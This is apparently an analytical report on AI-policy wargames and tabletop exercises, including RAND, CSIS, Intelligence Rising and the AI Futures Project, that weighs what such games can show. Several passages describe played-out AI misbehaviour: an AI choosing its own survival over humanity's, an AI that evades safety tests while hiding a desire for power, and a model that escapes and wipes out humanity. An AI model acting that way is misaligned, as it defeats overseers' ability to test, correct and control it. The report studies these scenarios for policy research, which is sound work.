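Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. People can support this without settling either debate, and it would also help in a natural outbreak. Early warning limits the damage from a release but would not stop anyone from making another virus, which is presumably why participants also asked for better monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence work.

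### What only the developer knows

In Two Moonshots, participants first see intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and it wants direct government support. Each turn depends on a technical claim that officials cannot easily check. The first is that AGI is feasible within 12 months. The second is that the threshold amounts to AGI, and the evidence for it comes from the company asking for support.

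Participants spent some of their time considering how to help AI companies move faster. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies as the technology became more powerful.

The European exercises begin roughly where a policy of supporting an AI company might lead. The government has publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals are now using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials, playing cabinet members, had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and might have slanted. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the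 political and economic damage of turning against a national champion. The comparison with Two Moonshots is loose, because different people in different countries played a different scenario. But it shows how supporting a company can make it harder to act against that company later, which is easy to miss when an exercise ends soon after the company asks for support.

The same dependence came up in Robot Insurgency. Participants noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector, so the government might need AI laboratories' help to analyse a rogue model quickly. It would also need information from the owners of affected networks and cooperation from robot manufacturers, some of them abroad.

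Participants in Robot Insurgency suggested two remedies. Some wanted the government to have its own capacity for rapid analysis, and others wanted a standing partnership with the laboratories. A partnership would probably be quicker to set up, but it would give the government no independent check on the laboratories. The European officials prioritized independent technical capacity and regular information from developers. Shamir and colleagues point out that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to obtain that information. In the FlowGPT case, ministers might have obtained better information if they had attached conditions earlier to the funding that made them reluctant to act.

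### When anyone can copy the model

In their first turn, the European officials could press FlowGPT's developer to act. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, block accounts and tighten safeguards. The second turn introduced a competing model with equivalent capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Criminals shut out of FlowGPT could switch to the new model, so even a perfect agreement with FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the attacks.

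After that, officials had to rely more on protecting likely targets. They proposed, for example, simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. But national agencies could not tell whom to help first, because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were. A government has to do that assessment before a crisis.

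The officials also had to decide whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted allies or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. Broad sharing would protect more victims from the same criminals, but it could show a hostile government where defences were weak. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and participants wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

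The new model undercut the officials' position so completely because the designers made it as capable as FlowGPT. If open models were a year behind, pressure on the developer would still leave a year to strengthen defences.

### Thresholds and missing plans

FlowGPT's criminal users carry out many attacks, each of which the police might treat as routine. Participants therefore struggled to say when the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, and they wanted governments to agree on triggers in advance. Participants in Ottawa similarly proposed objective measures of AI capability, with a planned response for each milestone. In Viral Uplift, participants debated where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence.

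Such thresholds are hard to write. A threshold based on deaths or a major power cut would not cover thousands of small thefts. If it is based on total losses, officials might need weeks to calculate whether it has been reached. Attackers can also use a public threshold to judge how much they can do without setting off a response.

Participants in Robot Insurgency asked for a plan for shutting down dangerous machines, ways to deter other states from taking advantage while the US government was busy, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In every run, at least some participants thought defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during a cyberattack.

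RAND's method tends to produce findings of this kind, and the European exercises used it too. The Ottawa workshop provides a partial check because it used a different format. Its participants also called for emergency plans, early warning and reporting of AI incidents. However, CIGI drew the workshop's main messages from background literature as well as from the discussion.

### Racing or seeking an understanding with China

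In Two Moonshots, participants disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company did. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage were more willing to consider measures that would speed up US development but could destabilise relations with China. Predd and colleagues report that participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended accelerating US progress or obstructing China's. Those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China.

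The stag hunt from the first section shows why the two beliefs should be kept separate. Someone who believes in a lasting first-mover advantage is roughly in the position of the state that would find being left behind a disaster, with a payoff of −5, and so holds back only if it is very sure its rival will too.

If the same person also thinks an all-out race would end with an AI nobody controls, the value of both sides racing falls from 2 to −5. The result is then −5 whatever the state does if the rival races. If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4 and racing 3. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing at every level of confidence. A person can fully believe in the first-mover advantage and still prefer an agreement, provided they fear an all-out race as much as losing one.

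Participants' sense of how much time they had also affected their advice. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. How long they thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person may conclude from the company's announcement that the time to act has come. Someone who defines it as AI that rapidly becomes superhuman might think there is still time to consult Congress and allies.

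A discussion cannot easily show whether these beliefs produced the recommendations or the other way round. Someone who already wants to confront China has a motive to believe in the first-mover advantage. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last, but even well-informed analysts would find that difficult because it depends on how fast a rival can catch up and what the leader does in the meantime. Before the CSIS game, Representative Michael McCaul put China three to five months behind the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Two people could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

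Participants in the Canadian workshop discussed futures in which one of the two main contenders in the race, the United States or China, alone controlled a superintelligence. Those considering Chinese control identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants expected shared values to make American control safer for Canada. When someone asked what would happen if US politics changed the alliance, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on America's good side.

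Yet in the discussion of American control, several people considered nuclear confrontation the main danger, because an adversary might attack before the gap in power became too wide. Some added that a mistaken belief that a country had superintelligence could be enough to start a conflict. This is a problem for the participants in Two Moonshots who wanted to race, because if the first-mover advantage lasts, it gives the leader more reason to hurry but also gives everyone else more reason to strike first.

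Participants were much more willing to work with China in the second turn of Robot Insurgency. In all four runs, they considered international cooperation, including with China, vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing ready before any such crisis. By then, however, they had learned that China was not the attacker, whereas in Two Moonshots China was the rival from the start.

### AI attacks in a Pacific war

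The US Army and CSIS exercises used a setting that American officials know well, a crisis with China or an unnamed adversary in the Pacific. Both were set in 2027, although US intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

In the Army's exercise, an adversary used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks on military networks, adapting to the Army's defences faster than people could keep up. An independent organisation ran the event as a seminar. Each of the 14 executives suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers and officials then asked questions. The discussion centred on how much freedom to give defensive AI agents. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, said the Army already used AI well to detect intrusions and now needed agents that could also respond to them.

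The premise strongly favoured autonomy, because a defence that waits for human approval will lose if attacks adapt faster than humans can react. Mistakes by an agent are the harder problem. An agent might, for example, shut down a network that commanders need in the middle of a battle. Seminar participants can raise that possibility, but they cannot establish how often it would happen.

In the CSIS game, a bipartisan group of lawmakers played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. In the scenario, China has begun a huge military exercise that effectively quarantines Taiwan, and US officials cannot tell whether it is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Suspected Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private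 companies that run them, and whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse.

Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread across ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent. Over three moves, the game developed as follows:

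- The lawmakers spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days.
- The lawmakers protected the main transport hubs. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and the government.
- The lawmakers continued to defend a wide range of targets. Red Kraken attacked AI logistics software they had left undefended, corrupting the data that planners use to schedule cargo.

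CSIS concludes that attacks that do no permanent damage could gain Beijing valuable time by delaying US forces and leaving Washington unsure what the attacks meant. That is plausible, but the game's rules also made a broad defence look bad. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, an attacker who saw this could put six on each of five targets and win all five. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began, so the account of the moves comes from CSIS.

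### What governments did afterwards

The clearest effect on policy followed the Army's exercise. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, told staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", which would set how much risk the Army should accept from AI agents under different conditions. Humans might approve most actions in peacetime, but agents might act alone during a heavy attack in areas that people now control. Eubank said that none of the 19 points he had written down during the exercise was a product.

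The Army also planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested during the exercise and test them with two cyber defence units, Breaking Defense reports. It had set aside rapid-procurement money before the exercise, which therefore probably influenced what the Army bought more than whether it bought anything. Technology executives made the suggestions, and the Army intended to choose from what the industry had already developed. Some of those companies may have stood to gain from the advice. The idea of a continuum is less tied to any particular product, but the policy had not yet been written when Eubank described it.

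After its game, CSIS recommended that Congress pass a long-term renewal of the law on sharing cybersecurity information and extend grants to state and local governments. It also supported a bill to widen access to cybersecurity help, but members had introduced the bill in June, a month before they played, so the game cannot have prompted it. CSIS urged Congress to fund more games with AI opponents and to test draft laws against them, working with think tanks such as CSIS. The European and Canadian exercises also produced advice for governments. Even if a government later adopts some of this advice, the exercise may have had little influence on the decision, since officials hear similar proposals from many other people.

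More exercises may follow. Finance ministers and central bank governors from the G7 group of wealthy democracies met in Bangkok in October 2026 and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on attacks by frontier AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, attributes the news to Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, and describes joint exercises to test how the financial system would cope. The more cautious official communiqué said that the ministers and governors had discussed AI's effect on cyber risk and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. Radiocor's *G7* treats this as only partial confirmation of the plan.

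Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at companies including Anthropic have been working through what might happen politically after a catastrophic AI event, including the possibility that the public turns against the companies. By contrast, the participants in Robot Insurgency who discussed public reaction mainly wanted to prevent panic and direct people towards useful work.

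## What happens when players race to build advanced AI?

When teams play governments and AI companies, they usually race. They also negotiate limits on AI, but these are fragile and can collapse once one side seems about to win. RAND's Day After exercises cannot show a race developing, because the designers write the second turn in advance. In two other exercises, the players' moves shape events over months or years of simulated time. Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities, covers a decade or more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise covering the much shorter period in which AI systems overtake human experts.

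### From free role-play to fixed rules

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had the idea for Intelligence Rising after a three-person role-play in 2017, "which did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. From 2018 he ran role-plays in which players chose their own parts and could attempt anything. A facilitator decided what each action achieved, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how the world worked.

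Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe more than 30 events with between three and 70 participants. They asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be one the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This rule is sensible because players who always chose the most likely move would create a world with fewer surprises than the real one.

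The free-form games covered so many subjects that the team had trouble finding patterns, so it wrote a more structured version for eight players. The roles were the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. CSER reports that fixed powers and research options made games more consistent and easier to facilitate. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, by 2025 the companies could also be OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a full game took four to five hours.

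A set of slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, explains the rules. Each team has hard (military), soft (influence), cyber and budget powers. It takes two actions in each half-hour round and may keep one of them secret. Each team also has AI researchers, or "talent", and must assign all of them every round. The researchers advance along a technology tree, a chart in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones.

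The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to decide whether a project succeeds. A five or a six counts as a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. If a single success is enough, three dice give a 70 per cent chance and five give 87 per cent. Success brings more resources. For example, a general language model can add a unit of talent, and a product based on it can add to the budget, so a team that gets ahead early finds it easier to stay ahead.

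A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above everyone else's for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology, such as AGI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops such a technology without enough safety research. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together.

### What facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) looks for recurring patterns in 43 games played over four years. It finds that technology companies in these games generally end up racing one another. The companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. Players frequently reach international agreements on AI, which then come under strain. Cybersecurity matters a great deal, and an unexpected crisis can change a game's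 course.

In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI. The designers told Axios that their concern about this had grown over time. Ross Gruetzemacher, who runs many of the games, also said that the race depends heavily on who holds power in Washington, and that players may still prioritize safety if they treat it as part of national security.

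Avin and colleagues noticed some of these patterns early. In almost every game, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. The researchers also thought that cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome. Players agreed more easily if they were inclined to cooperate, started early or saw a common threat, such as an unsafe system nearing completion.

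The 43-game study draws on its facilitators' experience. They saw more games than anyone else and knew about the secret moves, but they had also decided what many of the moves achieved. Three of the study's four authors had written the 2020 paper on the game's design. People remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and words such as "generally" and "often" are hard to convert into rates. The study is therefore better evidence that these things can happen among intelligent players than of how often they would happen.

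The designers admit several limits of the game. Most players have some idea of what a US president wants, but know much less about running a technology company. As the technology tree grows, players may feel overwhelmed and pick a project at random or settle for the first one that seems good enough. The game also shows AI only from the perspective of powerful people. Gruetzemacher finds that people playing online lose interest or start answering email.

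### How one agreement fell apart

Gruetzemacher ran one of the online games for five people from AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Two played the United States, and the other three played China, Alphabet and Tencent. Several of them later wrote accounts of their aims, which historians of real crises seldom have from every side.

China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. China's player had played before and knew that a three-point lead would win. From the first round, China used secret actions to build its cyber power. In public, it complained about the pace of AI progress and asked the Americans to share their technology. Alphabet assigned its researchers to new products and capabilities and spent money on hiring more of them.

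The United States then tried to organise cooperation, first by pledging to make all safety research public and then by negotiating a treaty, the Singapore Agreement, under which each government would stop its own company's work on more capable AI. China gave up some cyber power as part of the bargaining. Both sides lost ships in a clash near Taiwan, but China backed down because the talks could not continue without peace.

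The treaty did not bind companies that the game master controlled, such as OpenAI, and they kept advancing. It also lacked a promise from an early draft that China would not hack anyone. China's player left that line out of a revised draft, and the American player, who had to sign at once to finish the deal that round, did not notice.

China's cyber lead then came close to the winning margin. To stop China from winning, the United States told Alphabet it would ignore research on autonomous cyber weapons, even though this breached the treaty the United States had promoted. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, which put AGI within reach. It worried that an outside company would reach transformative AI first, and it believed it had done more safety research than anyone else. The American team had already used both its actions for the turn, and one of its players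 could not think of a response in the remaining two minutes.

In one game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers with three points of hard power and seven of cyber power. This left Alphabet with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, which failed. The United States offered to submit to Chinese leadership, but this also failed, on a dice roll. The United States responded to the attack with nuclear weapons, but China's coalition kept its cyber advantage, won, and later deployed a safe form of advanced AI.

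The later moves form a security dilemma. The Americans wanted to stop China from winning through cyber power, Alphabet wanted the most careful developer to get there first, and China had reason to fear an American AGI. Each could describe its own step as defensive, but each step frightened someone else. China's opening didn't fit this pattern, because its player had planned from the start to outmanoeuvre the Americans, expecting the others to be "nerdy and kind people" who would want a happy ending. The treaty made the Americans slower to notice that they were facing an ambitious rival.

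The scoring also forced the American team to act immediately or lose, because a three-point cyber lead ends the game after one round. A real advantage in hacking has no such deadline, so a government would have more time to check how large it was. The gaps in the treaty are more realistic. Real negotiators would also have to deal with companies outside the agreement, the lack of an independent inspector, and clauses that disappear between drafts.

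### An exercise in which someone plays the AI

Teams build AI in Intelligence Rising, and in the AI Futures Project's exercise some participants also play the AI. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

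| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | Ten to 14 years, with two years to a turn | One to three months to a turn |
| Playing time | Four to five hours | Three to four hours in Montréal; more than six in another game |
| Pace of AI progress | Depends on the teams' research and the dice | Follows a forecast unless the players slow it down |
| Who decides what the AI does | The facilitator, using dice and the safety research done so far | A player, whose goals are drawn at random |
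| How to win | A three-point lead or a safe transformative technology | No points; players pursue their characters' aims |

The forecast comes from AI 2027, the group's scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, which in turn influenced the exercise, so a game that unfolds much as the scenario does is weak evidence for it. Other people have adapted the exercise. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, by an organiser in Munich called Parzival, proposed a faster variant in which a month passes every ten minutes.

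The player who acts for the AI first draws its goals from a distribution that includes good goals, dangerous ones and mixtures of the two. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes rolling dice to do this in front of about a dozen people. His AI would choose its own survival over the good of humanity, though it was not evil. Because of the draw, the organisers don't have to decide in advance whether AI will be dangerous, but they still have to choose the odds. If they gave dangerous goals a weight of 60 per cent, the AI would threaten people in about six games in ten.

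Adler also points out that he was playing a system that would soon be cleverer than he was, so his plans were probably worse than those a real superintelligence would make. The game could understate or overstate what a real system could do. A real system might find a way to take over that no player would think of, but the facilitator can also grant a player powers that no real system would have.

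### A cautious government in Washington or Beijing

One participant took part in two versions of the exercise. In one, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these traits instead, and it considered both a loss of control over AI and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved much as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

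Bargaining power is a plausible explanation. The United States had more computing power and international influence. Without a deal, it would probably win the race, though at some risk of an AI takeover. China was therefore glad to accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future. It could not even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. When China was the cautious side, it had nothing to offer an American government and company that did not worry about a takeover. Even if it put all its resources into catching up, it would still be in a weak position.

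Each version was played only once, which is very little evidence. Even if the choice of government made no difference and every game were a coin toss, two games would end differently half the time. The goals drawn for the AI may also have differed, and friendlier goals could have saved the humans in either game. The Chinese version started about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. One of the organisers thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and wanted to try again.

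The same game showed some less obvious ways to lose. Before it was superhuman, the AI gained a lot of influence through persuasion because everyone important relied on AI advisers. The American companies ran safety tests for flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided, and missed its desire for power. After missiles destroyed much of the world's computing hardware, Taiwan became more important because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to what was left.

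One reader of an account of the game objected that the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with different instructions, not a handful. The organiser replied that the game had included many small factions, but the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to influential people. Modelling only the large factions is reasonable if power is that concentrated, but the organisers had to assume it would be.

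### What players learned and where rulings got in the way

Players often say that a game made them feel something they had only understood in the abstract. The American player who ran out of time in the online game was disturbed by how easily a slim chance of winning had overcome the wish to cooperate, and came to believe that a catastrophe might result from a couple of minutes of panic. China's player hoped that the others had learned to be careful with ruthless partners. Players can learn such lessons about how it feels to decide under pressure even from a game that forecasts poorly. The American player also admitted to switching between two roles, a plausible administration and a less plausible altruist in government, so the moves are a poor guide to how Washington would act.

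Both formats depend on quick rulings. Gruetzemacher said later that he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its AGI research secret, but the move had caught him off guard. Alphabet's player had wanted to act in secret but hadn't understood how. A clearer rule might have prevented the Chinese attack. A participant in the AI Futures exercise was frustrated that the response to a creative strategy depended on what the game master had time to work out on the spot. The same person thought a different 90-minute game had taught about as much.

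### A version for animal advocates

The AI Futures format has also been useful outside security. In September 2025, 19 leaders of animal-advocacy organisations met in Warsaw to see whether their strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* reports that they took roles matching their expertise, from governments and AI companies to meat producers and funders, and played four rounds in three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in Africa.

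The US team banned cultivated meat in the first round, which stalled that industry in America. Campaigns against the Chinese system in Africa made little difference to consumers, who cared about price and supply. Advocates organised a strike of vegan employees at an AI company, and it worked until the company reached AGI and no longer needed them. Meanwhile, sympathetic staff at AI companies became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars.

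The players concluded that public campaigns take too long when events move this fast, and that advocates should be ready for brief opportunities and sudden donations. Some felt badly unprepared. But the great powers dominated the game, which ended close to a world war, as an earlier run had. Sentient Futures says that next time it would make players spend more of their actions on animals. Both runs used a format built around a race between the United States and China, so the repeated ending adds little evidence that real states would fight.

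### From players to states

People can race in a game for reasons that do not apply to governments, such as the scoring. Suppose a team in Intelligence Rising can either let a rival win or gamble on a transformative technology that will be safe with probability *s*. If the gamble fails, everyone loses. If the team's own victory is worth 1, everyone's defeat 0 and the rival's victory *v*, then gambling is worth *s* on average and waiting is worth *v*, so the team should gamble only if *s* is greater than *v*.

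A leader who thinks a rival's victory would be 80 per cent as good as their own should gamble only if the technology is more than 80 per cent likely to be safe. A player who cares only about winning places no value on a rival's victory, so any chance is worth taking. The American player realised too late that another team's victory was better than everyone's defeat. A real government would presumably realise this sooner, although one that expected to be conquered might place quite a low value on a rival's victory.

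The rules push players towards research in other ways too. Every team must assign all its talent each round, so a team that wants to slow down has to find safer projects for its researchers. And because the rules don't allow a shared victory, lasting restraint looks more like the prisoner's dilemma than the stag hunt. The designers could reasonably answer that real companies don't leave their researchers idle either, and that a lead in AI does bring money and recruits. If so, the rules describe real incentives, but the evidence for those incentives has to come from outside the game.

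The AI Futures exercise is less open to this objection, because it has no points and participants are asked to behave realistically. Its players also do not always race, as the American-led pause shows. Its outcome depends more on the starting situation, including how worried each government is and how many months remain.

Players' beliefs can push a game toward a race or away from one. The AI Safety Camp players wanted to cooperate, so their treaty did not fail simply because the game had attracted aggressive players. But they already knew the arguments about AI races and may have recognised the scenario. China's player doubted that real leaders would see so clearly that Alphabet was about to build a world-changing AI, and thought that Chinese politicians worry more about their own positions at home than about outwitting foreigners. Such domestic politics could slow a race or speed it up,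 and are hard for a single player to represent.

Facilitators can also steer players without meaning to. In the online game, China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. A facilitator had therefore helped to suggest the attack on Alphabet, the sort of event that facilitators report as a pattern.

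He also moderated a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, he told the players that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. When nobody spent anything on safety, he told them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time. The teams ignored his advice to cooperate and raced anyway. One deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity. The players chose to race, but the link between racing and extinction came from the game's rules and his rulings. TIME notes that the designers' view of AI as imminent and probably dangerous is "baked into" those rules.

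The designers accept much of this. They told TIME that the game is a flawed tool for prediction, and Gruetzemacher said he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Avin and colleagues defend the compressed timeline by arguing that role-play is best suited to large, uncertain changes, that a shorter timeline makes a better game, and that leaders would need preparation if such changes did come within decades. They point out the bias in every debrief, where players can also dispute the facilitator's rulings. Axios reported that by 2025 the designers had almost the opposite problem, because AI was changing faster than they could update the game.

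These are good answers for a teaching game, but they are less convincing when the same games are used as evidence about AI races. The number of disasters partly reflects the design, as in Tecott's example of nuclear escalation in a teaching game. Players closer to power might also behave differently. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race and play them against each other. The details of these exercises are classified.

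The American player in the online game suggested adding a victory that all the teams could share, which would help to separate the players' motives from the effects of the scoring. If similar groups raced just as often with and without a shared victory, the lack of one could not be the main reason they race.

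## Can a wargame test a claim about a technology?

Playing Intelligence Rising both with and without a shared victory would turn it into an experimental wargame, in which organisers run a game many times and vary one feature between groups to estimate its effect. Researchers have used such games to test claims about drones, cyberattacks, small nuclear weapons and AI. The games can show that a feature changes what players decide, but showing that it makes no difference takes far more players than most organisers can recruit.

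There are many claims to test. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists ways in which AI might make nuclear war more likely, including accidents, miscalculation by machines and the speed of AI-enabled fighting.

### What has to stay the same

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, starts from these two cases and asks whether states retaliate less when they lose a drone rather than a crewed aircraft. The cases alone can't settle this, because the jet was Russia's second loss in two months. Russia might have reacted more strongly the second time even if Turkey had shot down another drone, and there is no way to observe what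 it would have done.

Organisers can replay an invented crisis, giving some groups a drone and others a jet. For the comparison to be fair, they must assign players to versions at random, so that bold players or experts don't collect in one group. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds four requirements. Organisers must be able to repeat the game exactly and must change only the feature under study. They should record moves in a form that needs little interpretation, and neither they nor the rules should push players towards one answer.

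Most of the exercises in the earlier sections break at least one of these rules, usually for good reasons. RAND adjusted its Robot Insurgency script between runs to get better discussions. In the online game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator told China's player that other countries would condone military force, the kind of hint an experiment has to exclude.

Changing only one feature of a technology is hard. A drone has no crew, but it is also cheaper than the aircraft it replaces, and players may react to either difference. Live opponents also make games diverge, so most experimenters script the adversary and give up what Schelling considered the main reason for gaming.

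### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board. Both versions ran at the same time so that real news could not affect one more than the other.

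All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a military strike in retaliation, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but a split this complete would be unlikely by chance. Suppose that three of the seven would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so chance would put those three in the crewed-aircraft group once in 35 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time.

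The teams' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it ("Send them a bill for the MQ-1"), and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". These players still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. On another team, an officer argued for moving forces into position before using any, but his teammates overruled him.

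The game could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew dying. A survey of 158 military officers came closer to doing so by varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. But the game's players were also from the military, and a president might pay more attention to public opinion than either group.

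The seven teams' play is also evidence only about how likely an incident is to escalate, not about how many incidents there would be. In Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations because no personnel are at risk. Another of his wargames suggested that players are also more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. If each incident were half as likely to escalate but there were three times as many incidents, the number of escalations would rise by half.

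### Hacking the other side's nuclear weapons

The International Crisis War Game is much larger. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report results from 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it at the US Naval War College, at several universities, at a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts in Thailand, and online. Teams of four to six play the cabinet of Our State, which is in a dispute with its equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and readies its nuclear forces. For each scenario, the team writes a plan and chooses from a list of 16 actions.

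The researchers varied whether teams had an exploit, a way to hack into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching, and whether they had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State could do the same to them. Theorists had predicted three different effects of such technology: that a state afraid of losing its weapons would use them early, that uncertainty would make states cautious, and that confidence in their own hacking would make them aggressive.

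| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Hacked the rival's nuclear command, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Just over 30% of teams without an exploit |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | As above |

Schneider and colleagues give these percentages without significance tests, but rough tests are possible if the four groups were about the same size. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, all nine would have had one by chance about once in 700 times. The difference in nuclear alerts, 40 per cent against 28, is much weaker evidence. With about 57 teams in each group compared, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

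The game is therefore good evidence against the first prediction, at least for these players. Teams that had only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and many of their members said in a survey that the vulnerability had restrained them. Some teams instead addressed it in a worrying way, by giving lower-ranking commanders or an automatic system the authority to launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the only attack was on the command system, and planned to inform Other State.

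Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence in the exploit. That is plausible, but the handout told players that the exploit had "a high probability of success", so teams that relied on it were partly just believing the organisers. The last column of the table is better evidence of overconfidence. Almost a third of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans, with no information about whether it would work. Some vulnerable teams also planned to repair their systems, although their handout said it was unclear how to do so.

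The teams that invented an exploit also weakened the experiment, because they were no longer a clean comparison group. If believing in an exploit makes teams more aggressive, the true effect may be larger than the one in the table. But the researchers deliberately made the exploit extremely powerful, so that if it had no effect, they could say that even the worst case did not matter. Since it did have an effect, the result applies to leaders who believe they can disable an enemy's whole arsenal, and less clearly to leaders with a more ordinary hacking tool.

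### A game and a survey disagree

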